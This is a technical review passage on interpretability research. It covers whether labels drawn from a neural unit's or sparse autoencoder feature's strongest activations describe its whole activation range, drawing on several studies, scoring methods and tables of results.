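The formula used to measure this match determines how much of the unit's activation range counts. Oikarinen and Weng tried four. Plain cosine similarity, which uses all the images, worked poorly, and they suspect it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The formula they chose relies on the images that activate the unit most strongly, about 100 out of 50,000. Their main numerical test used units in the network's final layer, where the right label is known because each unit stands for one category. Top images should describe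 such units unusually well, so the test provides weaker evidence about units in earlier layers. An appendix discusses the limits of judging a label by a unit's top five images and shows a wider range of images for some units.

### Different concepts at different levels of activation

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, studied a unit's weaker activations as well as its strongest. They took the unit's activation at every location in every image, left out the zeros, and sorted the remaining values into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three labels, joined as in "street AND NOT building", whose regions overlapped most with the places where the unit's activation fell in that range.

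The best combination often changed from one range to the next. In many units the change was gradual, from general concepts such as buildings or sky at low activations to more specific objects at high ones. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a label based on its top range would have missed two of the three.

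The lowest activations often had no clear subject. To recognise such cases, La Rosa and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, whose activations mean nothing, and noted which combinations it returned. These were mostly colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". If the search returned a combination of this kind for a range of a trained unit's activations, they called that range unspecialised.

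| Range of activation | ResNet-18, which sets negative values to zero | DenseNet-161, tested where negative values remain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 5% |
| Second | 37% | 60% |
| Middle | 1% | 95% |
| Fourth | 0% | 30% |
| Highest | 0% | 5% |

(Share of 128 units in which the range was unspecialised.)

The unspecialised activations are those near zero, which are the lowest in ResNet-18 but in the middle of the range in DenseNet-161. DenseNet-161's most negative activations were specialised as often as its most positive ones. A unit in a layer without a rectifier can therefore have a specific subject at each end of its range, only one of which appears in its top images, much as Gondur and colleagues found for neurons in V4.

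La Rosa and colleagues also judged by eye whether the concepts attached to a unit were related. They found unrelated concepts in about 85% of units across all five ranges, while an earlier study had found them in the top range of 31% of units. This difference doesn't show that the lower ranges are more mixed than the top one, because unrelated concepts are more likely to turn up in five ranges than in one. If each range had an independent 31% chance of containing them, 84% of units would have them in at least one range. The combinations of concepts are also rough descriptions. In the top range of ResNet-18, the overlap between the chosen regions and the unit's activity averaged only 9% of the area covered by either.

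*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds. At lower activations, most of the images that drive it show dogs and similar animals. The descriptions of this unit produced by Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all covered the snow but left out the dogs.

Their alternative describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. If a unit's description is 3 × dog + 2 × cat, an image that certainly contains a dog and has a 10% chance of containing a cat gets a predicted activation of 3.2. The method chooses the concepts and weights that best predict activations over the whole range, and uses four or five concepts per unit on average.

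For units in the last block of ResNet-50, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Much of the advantage comes from using more concepts. When a later study limited both methods to one concept per unit, the scores were 0.24 and 0.19. Even 0.38 is low, since the description then accounts for about 14% of the variance in a unit's activation.

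A second test replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. A score of 1 means that the network's errors did not change, and a score of 0 means that they changed as much as if the unit had given its average activation to every image. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Describing the whole range of activations is therefore an improvement, but neither method comes close to replacing the unit.

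### Sparse autoencoder features at low activations

Sparse autoencoders are one response to the problem of units that respond to several subjects. They rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. If this succeeded completely, a feature's top examples would show the same concept as its weaker ones.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two features whose strongest activations show only part of what they respond to. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. For each token (a word or part of a word), the autoencoder activates 8 of its 6,144 features. One feature's strongest activations all came from mentions of nuclear weapons. Its weaker ones came from passages about international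 conflict more generally, such as troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature responded most to the Space Shuttle. At lower activations it responded to other spacecraft, but also to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

Kerrigan and colleagues describe this pattern as common, but they illustrate it with two features and do not count how often it occurs. The first feature could be tracking one graded subject, since international conflict is a broader topic that includes nuclear weapons, but the second feature's response to "shuttled" looks more like a mistake. The autoencoder's design may contribute to such mistakes by forcing it to activate eight features for every token, even if fewer would describe the token well.

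### Two ways to check a label, and what each misses

Whether a label leaves out too much depends on how researchers check it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem using a unit that detects pets. Among six test images, the unit activates for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Proposed label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap |
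|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The first check is the fraction of images activating the unit that fit the label. "Animal" scores as high as "pet", because the check leaves out animals that don't activate the unit, such as the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. A label that is too general can therefore get a perfect score. The second check is the fraction of images fitting the label that activate the unit. "Dog" and "cat" both get perfect scores despite being too narrow, because pictures of dogs can't show that cats also activate the unit. The overlap is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these, and only "pet" gets a perfect score on it.

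Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they call the first share recall and the second precision. Researchers who treat the unit as a detector of the labelled concept swap the two names. It is therefore safer to go by which images a study checked than by the name of its score.

Researchers have usually checked a unit's label by showing people the unit's top images and asking whether the label fits. Other studies generate images from a description and measure how strongly those images drive the unit. Lad and colleagues did something similar with their descriptions of V1 and V4 neurons, so a description that was accurate but too narrow could still have passed.

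Some studies use a mixture of top images and random ones, but this can also make a very poor label look nearly right. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 images activate a unit, and that a label fits all of those and 9,000 others. Only 10% of the images that fit the label activate the unit. But in a sample of ten top images and ten random ones, the label will fit all ten top images and typically one random image, so about 91% of the images it fits activate the unit.

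Oikarinen and colleagues turned these problems into two tests of the scores. The first randomly deletes half of a correct label's matches to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second adds false matches to imitate one that is too general. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tested passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, and two scores that combine precision and recall, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes could still have other faults.

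### Asking people about the whole range

A score that passes these tests is harder to compute, because someone has to decide whether the label fits images that do not activate the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to have people make those decisions, then correlate their answers with the unit's activation. Having three people judge each of 50,000 photographs would have cost about $600 for one label on one unit.

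Mistakes are also a problem when a label is rare. The online participants were wrong about 13% of the time. If a label fits 50 of the 50,000 photographs, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false matches, far more than the number of real ones.

The researchers reduced the cost in two steps. First, they favoured photographs where the unit's activation was far from its average and where SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, predicted that the label would fit. They gave the over-represented photographs less weight in the calculation, so that the estimate still applied to the whole collection. This cut the number of judgements about thirtyfold. Second, they combined people's answers with SigLIP's prediction according to how reliable the answers were, which saved roughly another factor of five. With both steps, two people judged 90 photographs for each label, at a cost of 72 cents.

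The study compared five labelling methods on 100 units from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, restricted to a single concept, did best with an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three scored about 0.12. Two of those three use large language models and can write much more detailed descriptions. The researchers think these descriptions were often too specific because the language models focused on the most activating images. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the entire range of activations.

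That explanation is plausible, but Linear Explanations may have scored higher partly because it used SigLIP to choose its labels and the study used SigLIP again to judge them. When the researchers left SigLIP's predictions out of the final judgement, the method still came first for both networks, but its lead over the runner-up was only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. All the scores were also very low. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variance in a unit's activation, although people's mistakes probably make the labels look somewhat worse than they are.

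### Guessing which image activates a feature more

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared the kinds of evidence used to describe a feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on two image networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which divide each picture into 256 patches. They then gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about one feature, showed it two new photographs, and asked it which photograph activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time.

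The researchers used four collections of photographs: two of bird species (NABirds and CUB), one of car models, and ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals. For each network and collection, they chose 1,000 features at random after excluding those that were almost never active, active too often, or active mainly in the background. Each feature had five pairs of photographs. The network represented the two photographs in a pair very similarly overall, but the feature's activation for one was less than 15% of its activation for the other. For the bird and car collections, the evaluator therefore had to find a specific difference between similar pictures.

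The evidence included top examples, bottom examples and edited reconstructions. The top examples were the photographs that activated the feature most, with coloured overlays to show where, and the bottom examples were those that activated it least. The reconstructions showed what a photograph looked like after the researchers had turned the feature up or down.

To make an edit, they changed the network's activity and converted the result back into a picture. If h is the activity at one patch, z is the feature's activation there, and w is the direction that the feature adds to the activity, then the edited activity is

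h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w.

A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. The researchers edited only the patches that contained most of the feature's activation, ran the rest of the network, and used a separate decoder to draw the picture.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description from top examples | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
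| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and edits | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top examples, bottom examples and edits | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

(Share of correct guesses for features of DINOv3.)

Bottom examples helped most, raising accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0% on NABirds and by about six points for the other birds and the cars. If every top example shows a flying bird with pale tail feathers, the evaluator can't tell whether the feature concerns the feathers, the pose or the flying. A similar bird with a dark tail rules out some of these possibilities if it barely activates the feature. On ImageNet the gain was only 2.2 points, probably because its categories differ so much that top examples are already enough for most pairs.

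Adding edited reconstructions to the top and bottom examples helped less, bringing accuracy on NABirds to 74.8%. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of network and collection. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where it fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. With 5,000 pairs, each percentage has a sampling error of about 0.6 points or slightly more, so no single gain of one or two points is strong evidence, but the consistency across collections suggests that the benefit is real.

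The edits are also imperfect evidence about the feature. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures back through the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. The decoder can't directly render features that describe the whole image, so for each of these they found the patch features that most influenced it and changed those together. The whole-image feature then moved in the intended direction 87% of the time.

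Replacing the pictures with a written description lowered the evaluator's score. In a smaller comparison with 200 NABirds features, it scored 72.9% with all three kinds of picture but only 67.1% with a one-sentence description based on them. The same model wrote the descriptions and made the guesses, so a difference in vocabulary between writer and reader can't explain the drop.

However, this experiment doesn't test most of a feature's range. The bottom examples are the lowest-activating photographs, and each test pair contrasts a strong activation with a very weak one. An evaluator could do well by recognising whether the feature is present, without knowing how its response varies between those extremes. The experiment shows that top examples alone often fail to identify the feature, but not how well an evaluator could predict intermediate activations from the examples.

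### The case for the strongest examples

Top examples may still be the right place to start. A feature adds its activation multiplied by a fixed direction to the network's activity, so an activation of 8 contributes four times as much to the input of later layers as an activation of 2. Weak activations may also be noise that arises because the network or the autoencoder separated concepts imperfectly. Kerrigan and colleagues call low activations of sparse autoencoder features noisier and less important than high ones. They credit this observation to Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, and to a larger study from 2024.

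Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect for ordinary units in their 2024 paper on Linear Explanations. They set the activation of one ResNet-50 unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed for each of 50,000 images. They then sorted the images by how strongly each had activated the unit.

| Images, starting with the most activating | Share of the unit's total effect, all layers | First layer | Last block |
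|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

This table partly supports both sides. The top 100 images had 7.6 times as much effect per image as the average image, and about 17 times as much as an image in the bottom half. In the last block, where units respond to more complex subjects, the top 100 had 10 times the average effect, compared with 1.6 times in the first layer. So strong activations matter more, especially in later layers, but they are so rare that the top 100 images account for only 1.5% of a unit's total effect. An account of what the unit does across all 50,000 images therefore has to include weaker activations too.

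The total may exaggerate the importance of weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng added up the size of every change, whether removing the unit made the network better or worse. If weak activations were pure noise, removing them would still change the output slightly for thousands of images, and those changes would add up. La Rosa and colleagues' finding that the lowest range is unspecialised in 93% of ResNet-18 units fits this idea, but that range covers only activations close to zero. The middle range, still well below the top, was almost never unspecialised in that network.

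Top examples may describe sparse autoencoder features better than they describe ordinary units. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this in their crowdsourcing study, reasoning that such features are more likely to have a single subject, but they did not test it. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *DUNE*, which compares 12 versions of a layer in the image network DINOv2. These include the original units, seven kinds of sparse autoencoder, and their own method, which splits each unit into parts that add up to the original. One score measured how similar a unit's top images were to one another, and another measured how well a single concept predicted the unit's activation over the whole collection.

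The two scores ranked the 12 versions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the full-range score, the best sparse autoencoder reached 33.0, compared with 10.5 for the original units. Judging by top images is therefore a reasonable way to choose between methods, but it is less reliable for close comparisons. A panel of language models rated the top images of one older method, Semi-NMF, as the most coherent, yet five of the sparse autoencoders beat it on the full-range score. Because these scores are averages over many units, they can't show whether a particular unit has a second subject among its weaker activations.

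When a feature is sparse, a label can also get a high full-range score while missing the weak activations. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 for 0.1% of images, 1 for another 0.9%, and zero for the rest. A label that fits only the first group misses nine tenths of the images that activate the feature, but its correlation with the activation is still 0.96. That high correlation is misleading only if the weak activations have more than a small effect.

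Weak activations may matter in some features. One feature in Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier responds to sports statistics, and the model gave a high probability to the "sports" category wherever the feature was active, even weakly. This is a correlation, and other features may have caused the classification. To find out, researchers would have to remove only the feature's weak activations and see whether the model's predictions changed.
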